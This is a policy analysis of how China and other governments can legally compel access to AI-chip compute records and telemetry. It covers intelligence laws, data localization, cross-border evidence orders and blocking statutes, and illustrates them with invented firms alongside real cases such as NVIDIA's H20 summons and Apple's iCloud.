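#### A Chinese cloud company's data centre abroad

A cloud company headquartered in Shenzhen might own a data centre in Johor through a Malaysian subsidiary. Mannheimer Swartling gives three reasons why such a subsidiary could comply with China's National Intelligence Law. China could claim that the law covers a Chinese group's foreign subsidiaries, since the text sets no geographical limit. Chinese citizens on the subsidiary's staff would have their own duties under the law. The parent could also order the subsidiary to cooperate, replacing its directors if necessary.

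Officials in Shenzhen could demand the records from the parent under Article 35 of the Data Security Law, and the parent has enough control over the subsidiary to get them. This would work even if the law does not apply in Malaysia, and Zhong Lun may well be right that it does not. The officials could learn the name, bill and usage of every customer in Johor, Chinese or not.

The Chinese government denies that it makes such demands. Zhang Yesui, then a vice-minister of foreign affairs, said in 2019 that China asks its companies to "strictly abide by local laws" abroad. A foreign customer could not enforce this statement of policy. Malaysian law might forbid the subsidiary to send the files, and local staff might refuse, but neither would help if administrators in Shenzhen could already open the database.

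Selat, the invented Malaysian-owned neocloud, is much harder for China to reach because it has no Chinese parent. But Beijing can find out how much computing the Hangzhou group rents from Selat by asking the group for its contract and invoices. Beijing would need another source for the records of Selat's other customers, or for Larkfield's telemetry, which would show it what Washington can see.

#### An American chipmaker's Chinese subsidiary

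If Larkfield runs its Shanghai office through a Chinese subsidiary, that subsidiary must obey Chinese law like any other company in China. Mannheimer Swartling concludes that the American parent does not fall under the National Intelligence Law, and that a subsidiary normally has no power to make its parent comply. In principle, then, Chinese officials can obtain records held by the Shanghai office, such as sales to Chinese customers, delivery addresses and correspondence about faulty chips.

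Larkfield has undone much of this protection by letting its Shanghai engineers log in to the telemetry database in Oregon. Article 35 does not limit the duty to cooperate to data stored in China. Lawyers could argue about whether the subsidiary has the Oregon data to give, but an officer at the Shanghai office could simply ask an engineer to run a search. Shortly before the intelligence law passed, Tanner heard a corporate cybersecurity specialist worry that officers could arrive at a firm's Beijing office, show their badges and demand technical help.

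Chinese law also requires companies to store some kinds of data in China, and foreign cloud companies generally work there through licensed local operators. Those operators may therefore already hold records about customers in China.

China can also pressure the American parent if the parent wants to keep selling there. The H20 case, described below, is the best example.

#### An employee with a remote login

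Chinese intelligence officers may find it easier to approach one of Larkfield's engineers in Shanghai than the subsidiary. Article 14 applies to citizens as well as organisations, and Tanner notes that if it is unclear whether the law covers a foreign company, officers could treat its staff as individuals instead. The US government's counterintelligence centre has warned that China's laws may compel Chinese nationals who work for American companies in China to assist Chinese intelligence (NCSC, 2023).

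The law does not expressly allow the engineer to decline to answer, and Article 7 requires secrecy about intelligence work. An engineer who told Larkfield's lawyers about the visit might be leaking a state secret, which can lead to detention or prosecution. The FCC quotes a 2012 congressional report that made the same point about Huawei, arguing that Chinese intelligence services "need only recruit working-level technicians or managers" and could bypass a company's leadership.

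A search by a support engineer can look like ordinary work. If Selat had reported overheating that week, Larkfield would have had no reason to wonder why someone in Shanghai had opened Selat's telemetry.

Location is a better guide to this risk than nationality. Articles 16 and 17 are not limited to Chinese citizens, so officers could also question an American engineer visiting Shanghai with a work laptop. Mannheimer Swartling think that the law technically applies to Chinese citizens abroad, but add that obeying it could often break local law. Chinese officers cannot openly enforce it against a Chinese citizen at Larkfield's headquarters in California, though they could put pressure on that employee's relatives in China or wait for the employee to visit. These risks justify watching which systems people can open while travelling, but not treating every Chinese colleague as a spy. The Cipher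 Brief's article describes foreign scrutiny of all Chinese citizens as one of the ways the law backfired on Beijing.

### The H20 summons

NVIDIA designed the H20, a weaker version of the H100, to comply with US limits on chip exports to China. The US government began requiring a licence to export it there in April 2025, then said in July that it would let sales resume. Meanwhile, members of Congress were promoting the Chip Security Act.

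On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, announced that it had summoned NVIDIA that day. It said that American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Citing the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, it told NVIDIA to explain the risk of backdoors in the H20 chip and to submit supporting materials.

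The Chinese term for such a summons is *yuetan*, roughly "an appointment for a talk." Regulators use it to press a company to explain or correct something before deciding whether to punish it. The CAC did not publicly invoke the National Intelligence Law or Article 35. It didn't need to, because NVIDIA wanted permission to keep selling in a very large market.

NVIDIA replied publicly that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. The next day *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, published a commentary headlined "Nvidia, how can I trust you?", which called for convincing proof. On 5 August NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, published a longer answer in English and Chinese. He argued that a secret kill switch would help hackers and hostile governments, and cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government scheme for encryption with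 built-in official access, which researchers found to be flawed. He also rejected a comparison with the features that let phone owners locate or wipe their phones remotely, because those are optional software under the user's control.

Later that month Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, said he hoped the company's response to the Chinese government would be sufficient. Neither side published any materials NVIDIA may have submitted. In August, Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had urged companies to avoid the H20, particularly for government work. In September, the *Financial Times* reported that the CAC had told large technology companies to stop buying another NVIDIA chip, the RTX Pro 6000D.

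The CAC's published demand concerned how the chip works. The agency is not known to have asked for telemetry or a list of NVIDIA's customers. The American parent company would normally hold the evidence that could settle how the chip works, such as firmware and design documents. The parent answered the demand, so China did not need to show that NVIDIA's local subsidiary controlled those documents, or that Chinese law applied in California.

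Reber would find it harder to give the same answer today. In 2025 he could describe monitoring software as optional, but Fleet Intelligence is now compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States. If the CAC summoned the company again, it could reasonably ask which machines send data to NVIDIA, what they send and which American officials can see it, and a full answer would contain compute records.

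### What the public record can show

Only a few Chinese demands on foreign companies are well documented. The one closest to a demand for compute records concerned the journalist Shi Tao. In 2005 a Chinese court sentenced him to ten years in prison after Yahoo had given the authorities information about his email account. The verdict cited the user details linked to a network address at a particular time, which US law would class as non-content. The public knows about the demand because the verdict named Yahoo as the source and campaigners published the verdict.

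Other cases show pressure on companies and staff more than demands for particular files. In March 2023 Chinese authorities raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American company that runs background checks on businesses, and detained five Chinese employees. Zhong Lun's guide describes an operation by the state security bureau in Suzhou against Capvision, a consultancy that connected clients with industry experts. The authorities said some of Capvision's clients had close links to foreign governments, armed forces and intelligence agencies, and ordered the company to correct its conduct. They publicised that operation themselves, which suggests they wanted other companies to take notice.

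More is publicly known about ordinary police requests than about intelligence demands. Apple, for example, includes mainland China in its published counts of government requests. Nobody publishes similar counts for Chinese intelligence demands, and there appears to be no public case in which Chinese officials obtained a foreign customer's compute records from a vendor.

Publicly known cases of Chinese intelligence demands are probably rare. The recipient has a legal duty of secrecy, and a company that depends on the Chinese market also has a commercial reason to keep quiet, so few disputes are likely to reach a courtroom where a reporter could find them. Tanner also wondered how hard Chinese lawyers would dare to push for foreign clients, since 2016 rules punish lawyers for statements or actions that officials consider a threat to national security. If officers went directly to an employee,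 the company might not know that it had anything to disclose.

A rough calculation shows how little the silence proves. If each demand independently has a 2 per cent chance of ever becoming public, then:

chance that no demand has become public = 0.98ⁿ, where n is the number of demands

If each demand independently has a 2 per cent chance of becoming public, the chance that none does is about 82 per cent for 10 demands and under 2 per cent for 200. The assumed 2 per cent is only a guess. For any similar figure, though, the absence of public cases is some evidence against hundreds of demands for compute records but almost none against a handful, which would be enough to concern a vendor with one sensitive database.

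The lack of published precedent doesn't support the opposite conclusion either. Zhong Lun's spokesperson told Yang that this was normal because such cases were rare, and nobody outside the Chinese government can show that this is wrong. The FCC considered the public evidence sufficient to decide whether to subsidise Huawei's equipment, but that decision required only a serious risk, not a finding that China had ever used the 2017 law to obtain a foreign customer's records.

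Better evidence might come from a company that refused a demand and stayed in China. In 2019, Yang found no public example of such a company, only companies that had left. Google closed its Chinese search engine in 2010 rather than continue censoring results. The FCC thought a company headquartered in China would probably not have the option to leave. Larkfield could close its Shanghai office if it had to, but the Shenzhen cloud company could hardly move its headquarters.

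## What do data localization rules and host countries' own powers add?

Data localization laws require companies to store data in a particular country, sometimes with a local operator. A foreign company that stays in China, for example, may have to store some records there and let a Chinese company run part of its business. Other countries have similar rules. The most reliable effect of these laws is to give the host state more access to the data, although governments usually present them as protection against other governments. Police can seize the machine that holds the local copy, and officials can give orders to the person or company in the country that maintains it. The home state keeps its access as long as the parent company can still open the data.

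Suppose Malaysia required Larkfield, the invented Californian chipmaker, to keep telemetry about chips in Malaysia on a server in Kuala Lumpur. Malaysian police could then seize readings that they would otherwise have had to request from the United States, but the rule wouldn't block any government that could already obtain them. US officials could still order Larkfield to produce the readings, even if it deleted the copy in Oregon, and the engineers in Shanghai would still have their logins.

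### A copy, an export ban or a local operator

The effect depends on which duty the law imposes:

| Duty | What the host state gains | What the home state keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Store a copy in the country | A machine to seize and local staff to order | Everything it could reach before |
| Keep the data in the country unless officials approve a transfer | The same, and a say over what leaves | Its power to order the parent to fetch the data, though obeying could break the host's law |
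| Let a local company run the service | A company that it can command without involving a foreign head office | Only what the foreign company can still obtain through its contract, shares or technical access |

*The Risks to Cybersecurity from Data Localization* (2025) calls laws that prohibit data transfers abroad "hard" localization. In practice, localization duties overlap. A 2022 Vietnamese decree requires foreign companies in a wide range of services to store certain data in Vietnam, according to Lee, writing for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank. The authorities can also make such a company open a local office, which lets them question its staff as well as seize the stored data.

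### What has to stay in China

China's Cybersecurity Law imposes its strictest storage duty on operators of "critical information infrastructure", meaning systems whose failure or leakage would seriously endanger national security or the public interest. These operators must store personal data and "important data" in China and pass a security assessment before sending any abroad. Chander (2026), in *The National Security Internet*, notes that the statute left the boundaries of this category open. A big Chinese cloud company could well fall within it, but Larkfield's sales office in Shanghai probably would not.

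Other companies also need approval to export important data, which 2024 regulations describe as data that could directly threaten national security, economic stability, social order or public health. A national map of AI data centres showing the number of chips in each could plausibly qualify, but an invoice for one customer's servers is much less likely to. Under rules from March 2024, a company can generally assume its data is not in this category unless the authorities have told it, or announced publicly, that it is. The rules also exempt many small transfers of personal data, and a company with a few hundred business customers would rarely have enough personal data to need an assessment.

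Shanghai made transfers easier still in April 2026, when new rules let companies registered anywhere in the city use a "negative list" of data that need extra checks before export. According to China Briefing's *Shanghai Data Export Negative List* (2026), the list covers reinsurance, shipping, meteorology and commercial trade such as retail and catering, and companies whose data fall outside it may qualify for simpler procedures. Larkfield might be able to send its Shanghai sales records to California with little trouble.

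This is looser than China's reputation suggests, but an official can reclassify the data after Larkfield has designed its systems. Even if Larkfield gets permission to send a copy abroad, the copy in Shanghai stays there. Chinese rules also treat remote access as an export, so an engineer in California may need the same approval to view a file on the Shanghai server as to download it.

### Amazon's and Microsoft's Chinese operators

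Cloud companies in China need a telecoms licence for data centre services, which foreign companies have generally been unable to hold. Amazon and Microsoft therefore license their technology to Chinese companies that run the services. Sinnet operates Amazon's cloud region in Beijing, and NWCD operates the one in Ningxia. In 2017 Amazon agreed to sell the Beijing region's hardware to Sinnet for up to 2 billion yuan (about $300 million at the time). 21Vianet has operated Microsoft's Azure cloud in China since 2014.

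A customer of these services signs a contract with the Chinese operator and uses an account separate from the vendor's global service. The operator therefore has the customer's name, bills and usage records. Chinese officials can use the powers described in the previous section against Sinnet or 21Vianet without Amazon or Microsoft knowing. An American company that wanted to rent out AI chips in China would normally need a similar arrangement.

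Since 2024 China has allowed full foreign ownership of data centre businesses in pilot areas of Beijing, Shanghai, Hainan and Shenzhen. A foreign company using the pilot would not need a local partner, but it would hold the records itself, in China, under Chinese law. If it had an American parent that could access the records, US authorities could demand them too.

### Apple's iCloud in China

In the best-known move to a local operator, Apple transferred the iCloud accounts of its mainland Chinese customers to Guizhou-Cloud Big Data (GCBD) on 28 February 2018. GCBD is owned by the provincial government of Guizhou. Apple said that new Chinese rules required a local company to operate cloud services. It had argued unsuccessfully against applying them to iCloud.

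Apple also moved the encryption keys for those accounts from the United States to China. Reuters reported at the time that Chinese authorities could now use their own legal system to ask Apple for the data, instead of having to go through American courts. Apple said that it controlled the keys, not GCBD, and that it had built no backdoors. In 2021 the *New York Times* reported that the keys were in the Chinese data centres and that GCBD had become the legal owner of the customers' data. The newspaper found no proof that the Chinese government had seen the data.

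The move mattered legally because Chinese officials could now address their demands to GCBD, a Chinese company. The US Stored Communications Act generally forbids American providers to give a foreign government the contents of communications, even for an investigation of a local crime, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum, a research group. From mid-2013 to mid-2017, Apple received 176 Chinese requests for users' data and handed over no content. Over the next three years, it reported providing content in nine cases, according to the *New York Times*. These numbers are small and cover only the requests that Apple counts.

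GCBD still operates iCloud in mainland China, where the service stores customers' photos, documents and other data. Apple does not say on its support pages whether these customers can turn on its strongest encryption, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), an article on a community news site.

Compute records never had as much protection as iCloud photos. The Act's restrictions on non-content records apply to disclosures to American government agencies, so a US provider may generally give a foreign government a customer's bill without a treaty or an American court order. Moving the bills to a local operator removes the vendor's chance to refuse, but US law did not ban the disclosure even before the move.

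### India's 2022 directions

The Indian government chose to tell companies which records to create. CERT-In's *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (2022), from India's cybersecurity agency, require data centres, cloud providers and some other companies to keep the following for at least five years after a customer leaves:

- the customer's verified name, address and contact numbers
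- the dates of hire and the purpose of hiring the service
- the network addresses the customer used, and the email and network address given at sign-up
- the customer's "ownership pattern"

All service providers, data centres and companies must also keep logs of their computer systems for 180 days "within the Indian jurisdiction". CERT-In can demand the logs at any time. To respond to or prevent cyber incidents, it can also order a company to supply other information, in a format "up to and including near real-time". It doesn't need a judge's approval for either demand.

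The agency's FAQ then made the storage rule less clear. According to Khaitan & Co's *Decoding the New CERT-In Directions* (2022), the answers allow companies to store logs abroad if they can produce them within a reasonable time. But another Indian law firm, JSA (2022), reads the answers as requiring any provider with users in India to keep logs and financial transaction records in Indian jurisdiction. Linklaters calls the answers unclear. A cautious company would keep a copy in India, where Indian police could seize it.

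The directions very probably cover a neocloud that rents out AI chips, as a cloud provider if it rents virtual machines or as a data centre operator if it rents whole servers in its own building. They have no exemption for AI computing, and the incidents that companies must report within six hours include attacks on AI systems. The answers also extend the directions to companies outside India, according to a summary on Mondaq, a site for law firms' articles.

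If Selat, the invented Malaysian neocloud, opened a data centre in Chennai, CERT-In could learn who was renting its chips, when and for what stated purpose. The list doesn't include the number of chips. Khaitan & Co report that by "ownership pattern" the agency means whether the customer is an individual, a partnership, a company and so on, with brief details of its key managers. A Singaporean subsidiary could therefore give a complete answer without naming a parent in Hangzhou. The system logs might fill some of these gaps, since Linklaters notes that the agency's examples of logs are not exhaustive, but it is arguable whether routine readings of a chip's temperature and load count as logs.

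Several providers of virtual private networks, which hide a user's network address, removed their physical servers from India in 2022 rather than collect customers' names. They kept serving Indian users from abroad. A company with thousands of AI chips in Chennai would find it harder to leave.

The rules have changed only a little since then. In June 2022 CERT-In responded to requests for more time for small firms and for verifying customers. A 2023 statute raised the maximum fine for ignoring the agency from 100,000 rupees to 10 million (very roughly $110,000), and company officers can still face up to a year in prison. In November 2026 the agency published guidelines on security audits for companies' AI systems, which call for the same six-hour reports and 180-day logs, according to Business Standard's *Cert-In calls for AI security audits, six-hour incident reporting by firms* (2026).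 The guidelines name no legal basis, start date or penalty, as Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* (2026) reports, so they add little to the binding rules.

### Demands that do not depend on storage

A state does not need a local copy of data if it can compel a company to retrieve it from abroad. Brazil's Supreme Court has approved such orders, according to a draft article by Chander (2025) on the national security internet. The European Union and the United Kingdom have more elaborate systems for obtaining data this way.

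#### The e-Evidence Regulation

The EU's e-Evidence Regulation has applied since 18 August 2026. It lets an authority in one member state send an order for data directly to a provider's office or legal representative in another, wherever the provider keeps the data. The provider normally has ten days to answer, or eight hours in an emergency. Companies outside the EU that offer covered services there must appoint a representative in the EU. All member states except Denmark take part.

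A prosecutor investigating any crime can order "subscriber data", which covers the customer's identity, billing and payment data, and the type and duration of the service. This puts billing data in the category that is easiest to obtain, settling a question that US law leaves open. Detailed activity logs and content normally require a judge and an offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years. A provider that ignores an order can face a fine of up to 2 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

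The Regulation covers services that store or process data for users, but only if storage is a "defining component" of the service. A neocloud that rents out bare chips could argue that storage is incidental, though many also sell storage. Larkfield might find that harder to argue, because its telemetry portal keeps customers' readings and displays them on request. If European data centres use the portal, a prosecutor in Lyon could argue that Larkfield is a provider under the Regulation.

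These orders are available only in criminal cases, such as an investigation of a European customer suspected of evading sanctions.

#### CLOUD Act agreements

The United Kingdom's CLOUD Act agreement with the United States took effect in October 2022, and Australia's in January 2024. The agreements remove the US ban on giving content to those governments, so British and Australian authorities can send orders directly to American providers. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, the obligation to comply still has to come from British or Australian law.

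Both agreements cover content and non-content data, and both apply only to serious crimes, defined as those with a maximum sentence of at least three years. Each order must identify a specific person, account, device or other target. A British investigator could ask for one suspect's usage records but not for a list of everyone who rents more than 1,000 chips. The two governments also may not use the agreements to target Americans or people in the United States.

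The United Kingdom made 20,142 requests under their agreement by mid-October 2024, and the United States made 63, according to a Justice Department report to Congress. Nearly all the British requests relied on powers used mainly to intercept live communications. The agreements matter less for compute records than one might infer from these figures, because US law generally did not stop providers from giving non-content data to foreign governments even before the agreements.

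#### The British order to Apple

British ministers can also order a company to keep the technical ability to help investigators. A "technical capability notice" under section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 can require a telecoms operator to be able to remove encryption it has applied. The minister needs a judicial commissioner's approval. The notice can go to a company outside the United Kingdom. The Act defines telecoms services broadly enough to include cloud storage.

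The dispute with Apple began over Advanced Data Protection, an optional iCloud feature that keeps the keys for most data only on users' devices. In February 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that the British government had secretly ordered Apple to preserve access to iCloud data. Apple stopped offering the feature to British users that month. According to a later court filing, described in Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor*, the order would cover communications and metadata of iCloud customers anywhere in the world. The government dropped the demand under American pressure but later made a new one covering only British users (Constantin 2026, *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order*).

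On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026), a court for national security cases, confirmed that the UK government had given Apple a notice. The government had argued that even confirming this would damage national security. The notice's contents remain secret, and the tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tribunal expects to hear that dispute in the first half of 2027. A government spokesperson told Martin that the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain an ability it has used for years.

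The case concerns personal content, but if a cloud company encrypted its customers' usage records so that it could no longer read them, British ministers might likewise order it to restore its own access. Keeping the design would then depend on whether the company was willing to leave the British market or, as Apple did, withdraw the feature there.

### Malaysia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates

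These three countries host or trade many of the AI chips that American companies export. None needs an AI-specific law to inspect a data centre in its territory.

Section 116B of Malaysia's Criminal Procedure Code entitles a police officer who lawfully searches a data centre to access computerised data, including the passwords, decryption codes and anything else needed to understand it. At Selat, a search could produce the customer list, the bills and the recent telemetry that the monitoring program leaves on each server. It could also produce an engineer's password for Larkfield's portal, which would give police up to a year of readings from Oregon. Section 116B is not limited to data stored in Malaysia, though a US court might well object.

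Malaysian regulators have their own reasons to request compute records. Since 2022, cloud providers with local operations have needed a licence from the communications regulator, which can require information from licensees. In July 2025 the trade ministry began requiring a permit to export or tranship high-performance American AI chips. A Malaysian official checking whether chips have left Johor would want serial numbers and location data, much as a US official would.

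Singapore's police can order a company to produce a document in its possession or power, without a judge's approval, if they consider it necessary for an investigation. They can also search computers they suspect are connected to a serious offence, including some computers outside Singapore. They can require decryption if the public prosecutor authorises it.

Singapore has already investigated shipments of AI servers. In February 2025 prosecutors charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had lied to suppliers about the servers' final recipients. The law minister said that the servers might contain NVIDIA chips and that Singapore companies had sent them on to Malaysia. Singapore asked the American and Malaysian authorities for information on where the servers went next. Its police could get the sales records within Singapore, but they needed another government's help to trace the servers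 abroad.

In the United Arab Emirates, prosecutors can authorise searches and seizures themselves. The country's financial free zones have their own commercial laws and courts, but federal criminal law still applies there, so a cloud company registered in one is still subject to these powers. Much less is publicly known about what the state security service can demand.

The Emirati government may not need a formal demand to see records. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who has also served as national security adviser, chairs G42, the Emirati company behind the country's largest AI data centres. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved sales of advanced chips to G42 on condition that it met strict security and reporting requirements. G42 must create records to meet those requirements, and the government is well placed to see them. There is no public evidence that the government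 has used this position to learn about a foreign customer.

Saudi Arabia has also considered giving up some of its powers to attract customers. A draft law it published in April 2025 would create "data embassies", in which a foreign country's law would govern data stored on Saudi soil. This could reduce the risk of a lawful Saudi order to hand over the data. But Saudi police could still reach the machines, and customers would have to trust the government to keep its promise.

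### Why governments now want local owners

Chander argues that governments increasingly distrust local storage alone and demand "data localization squared", in which local companies also control the servers. TikTok offered to keep American users' data on servers in the United States under additional safeguards, but in April 2024 Congress passed a law requiring the app's Chinese owners to sell it or face a ban. European "sovereign cloud" rules follow similar reasoning. In October 2026, India's government decided to move its own data off foreign servers and clouds and into Indian control, according to Madhyamam's *ഡാറ്റാ പ്രൊട്ടക്ഷൻ ആക്ട്* (2026).

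Requiring local control of data has a stronger security case than requiring local storage alone, because a government that wants to keep a vendor's home state from getting the data has to change who controls it. Governments also want evidence for local investigations without waiting months for a treaty request, and they worry that a foreign supplier might cut off a service in a crisis. The United States now acts on similar fears by limiting transfers of personal data to China and other "countries of concern", as Swire and Sacks (2026) describe in *Personal Data as a Dual-Use Technology*.

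Chander thinks local ownership rules do more harm than good because they reduce competition, invite retaliation and increase a government's power over its own people, while foreign agencies can still hack the data or buy it. The objection about hacking is weaker than it looks, because hacking takes effort and can fail, whereas ordering a cooperative parent company to hand over data is easy. The objection about domestic power seems stronger, because a local operator has no foreign head office to appeal to when its own government asks for too much.

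Localization can also weaken security. *The Risks to Cybersecurity from Data Localization* raises the concern that a company that cannot combine records from different countries may miss an attack that would be obvious in the combined data. Larkfield's fault detection has the same problem. If a defect appears in three chips in each of 20 countries, engineers who can see only one country's readings may attribute it to chance.

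For AI chips, local ownership leaves a large gap in protection even if a government accepts all these drawbacks. Selat is a Malaysian company with a data centre in Malaysia, but its telemetry is in Oregon because its supplier collects it there. Malaysia could forbid local companies to send such data abroad, but if the supplier insists on monitoring, as NVIDIA now does, those companies might not get the chips.

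## What happens when two states give opposite orders?

Some laws, known as blocking statutes, forbid companies to give data to a foreign authority unless the company has permission or uses an agreed legal channel. If the United States orders a company to produce a file and China forbids it, the company has to break one country's law. Courts in either country rarely accept the other's ban as a complete excuse, so the company will usually obey the government that can do it more harm.

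### Laws that forbid disclosure

| Law | Records it protects | What makes disclosure lawful | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's Data Security Law, Article 36 | Any data stored in China | Approval from the Chinese authorities | 5 million yuan (roughly $700,000) and loss of the business licence |
| China's Personal Information Protection Law, Article 41 | Personal data stored in China | Approval from the Chinese authorities | 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover |
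| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 48 | Personal data | An international agreement, or another ground for transfer in the GDPR | €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover |
| EU Data Act, Article 32 | Non-personal data that cloud providers hold in the EU | An international agreement, or certain safeguards in the foreign legal system | Each member state sets its own |
| US Stored Communications Act | Content | A CLOUD Act agreement, or an exception such as the customer's consent | Damages |

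Article 36 has the widest scope. Chen (2025), in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, explains that organisations may not give foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies any data stored in China without approval. The Chinese term for law enforcement can include regulators, so the ban probably applies to requests from BIS as well as the FBI. Larkfield's Shanghai office can normally send its sales records to California as ordinary business, but it needs approval if it is sending them because an American prosecutor asked. Article 36 does not protect a file stored in Oregon, even one about a Chinese company.

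Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign order to disclose personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. The Cross-Border Data Forum presumes that a CLOUD Act agreement would qualify, but the EU does not have one. Article 48 also gives compute records little protection, because it covers only personal data. An engineer's login is personal data, but a company's name, its bill and the temperature of its chips generally are not.

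Article 32 of the Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, matters more because it covers non-personal data. It protects whatever data of this kind a cloud provider holds in the EU, which should include the provider's own invoices and usage logs as well as customers' files. Providers must take adequate measures to prevent foreign government access that would conflict with EU or national law. If no international agreement applies and obeying a foreign order would risk such a conflict, the provider may comply only if the foreign legal system meets three conditions:

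- It requires the order to be specific, and to set out its reasons and why it is proportionate.
- A court there can review the provider's objection.
- That court can take account of the interests that EU law protects.

The provider can ask a national authority for its opinion, and may refuse the order if it gets no answer within a month. If it complies, it must disclose as little as it can.

This is weaker than a ban, because an American court order for usage records might well meet all three conditions. Prosecutors must give a judge specific facts, and the provider can object. A grand jury subpoena is less likely to meet them, since it usually gives no reasons. The provider also has to identify a conflicting law. The Act's preamble mentions trade secrets and promises of confidentiality, so a neocloud's contracts could help it show a conflict. But Article 32 does not cover a German neocloud's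 telemetry once it reaches a supplier's database in Oregon.

#### The gap in American law

The Cross-Border Data Forum describes the Stored Communications Act as a blocking statute too, but the Act only stops providers from giving foreign governments customers' content, not usage records. US law therefore lets a provider give a customer's computing bill to a foreign intelligence service, though it restricts giving the same bill to the FBI.

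A newer Justice Department rule, in force since April 2025, does not fill this gap. It restricts commercial deals that give China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or people and companies tied to them, access to Americans' sensitive personal data. It bans some deals and allows others, such as employment contracts, only if they meet security requirements. Most of the rule applies only above set amounts of data, such as financial data on more than 10,000 Americans or certain identifiers for more than 100,000.

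The rule also covers location data for more than 1,000 American devices, if the data are accurate to within 1,000 metres. But its definition of sensitive personal data excludes data that do not relate to an individual, including trade secrets. Most compute records are therefore outside the rule, including telemetry that shows which American data centre a chip is in. A large provider's customer accounts might be covered. The rule would not prevent Larkfield from giving its Shanghai engineers access to chip telemetry.

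### China's 2026 decrees

In April 2026 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued a decree for blocking particular foreign measures. Decree 835's official text is in Xinhua's *Regulations of the People's Republic of China on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial* (2026), and an international law firm explains how it works in CMS's *State Council Decree 835*:

1. The Ministry of Justice, with other agencies, decides whether a foreign measure is "improper". It considers international law, the foreign state's connection to the conduct it is regulating, harm to China and "other factors that should be considered".
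2. The ministry may announce its decision. No organisation or individual may carry out the measure or help to do so.
3. The ministry can also address a prohibition order to specific companies or people. Anyone who disobeys risks fines, trade restrictions, limits on sending data across the border, and travel bans.
4. The authorities can put foreign companies and individuals that help to implement the measure on a Malicious Entity List. They can then seize property in China, refuse visas and forbid Chinese companies to deal with those on the list.
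5. Chinese companies and citizens that suffer losses can sue whoever complied with the foreign measure.

The ban applies to everyone, but the decree lets only Chinese citizens and organisations apply for an exemption. A Malaysian or American company that needs to comply with a foreign order has no equivalent procedure.

It is unclear how far the decree reaches outside China. Article 4 claims a right to regulate conduct that has an "appropriate" connection to the country. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) says this increases the risk for decisions that companies make abroad. Under the same article, governments would settle overlapping claims through treaties or talks. Another law firm's note, Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026), says it is unclear what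 a company outside China would have to do in practice.

Decree 834, on supply chains, is one of two other decrees that affect companies that check where chips go. It lets Chinese authorities act against anyone who breaks Chinese rules when collecting supply-chain information in China. A chipmaker might break those rules by asking a Chinese server maker for its list of buyers. CTILS's *China Upgrades Countermeasure Toolbox* (2026) reports disagreement over whether it is risky to answer a foreign customer's routine questions, and finds no public case of a penalty for doing so. The decree also lets the authorities investigate foreign companies that break off "normal transactions" with Chinese companies, which could include refusing to supply them because of US export rules.

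Decree 837 has regulated Chinese companies' investments abroad since July 2026. According to China Briefing's *What China’s New ODI Regulation Mean for Multinationals* (2026), Article 22 restricts Chinese entities from giving data or evidence to foreign courts and enforcement agencies unless they follow Chinese law on secrets, data and export controls. The restriction could affect a Hangzhou company that sets up an AI subsidiary in Malaysia and then receives questions from BIS.

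China also has older blocking rules, which the Ministry of Commerce issued in 2021. They cover foreign measures that improperly stop Chinese companies from doing normal business with third countries. The ministry first used them on 2 May 2026, when it forbade compliance with US sanctions on five Chinese refineries accused of trading in Iranian oil. Debevoise notes that the order also binds foreign companies' Chinese subsidiaries and foreign nationals in China.

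### Two European investigations

The Ministry of Justice first used Decree 835 on 15 May 2026, in a dispute over a company's emails. Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, has subsidiaries in the EU. In April 2024 the European Commission inspected its Polish and Dutch offices without warning, looking for evidence of unfair state subsidies. The Commission wanted the subsidiaries' staff emails, which were on the parent company's servers in China (Mei, 2026, *China’s Countering Improper Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulation Blocked EU’s Extraterritorial Data Acquisition*). Nuctech refused, citing China's data security law.

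Nuctech asked two EU courts to suspend the investigation, and both refused. According to Geopolitechs' *Nuctech Case And A Clash Between China’s Anti-Extraterritorial Blocking Rules*, the Commission could demand the emails if computers in the European offices could open them, and Chinese law was not a valid reason to refuse. The ministry then announced that the Commission's demands were improper and that nobody was allowed to help carry them out.

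It made a second announcement on 19 August, about the Commission's investigation of JD.com, a Chinese online retailer that wanted to buy the German electronics chain Ceconomy for about $2.5 billion. Chinese authorities objected to what they called demands for extensive and unnecessary information about activities within China, according to *EU cross-border probe unfair* (2026), an article in the state-run China Daily. CMS points out that the announcement does not try to stop the investigation and does not specify which requests it covers. A supplier or bank that receives a question from Brussels therefore has to guess whether the announcement applies.

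A ban on disclosure may not help the company it is meant to protect. Geopolitechs describes a European subsidy investigation of Chinese paper makers in about 2010, in which Chinese banks withheld loan files because of confidentiality rules. The Commission replaced the missing figures with much higher interest rates, including rates for lower-rated companies in Taiwan, and concluded that the paper makers had received large subsidies. They challenged the decision in court and lost. An export regulator could similarly refuse a licence to any operator that could not identify its customers.

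### Washington's warning and Beijing's reply

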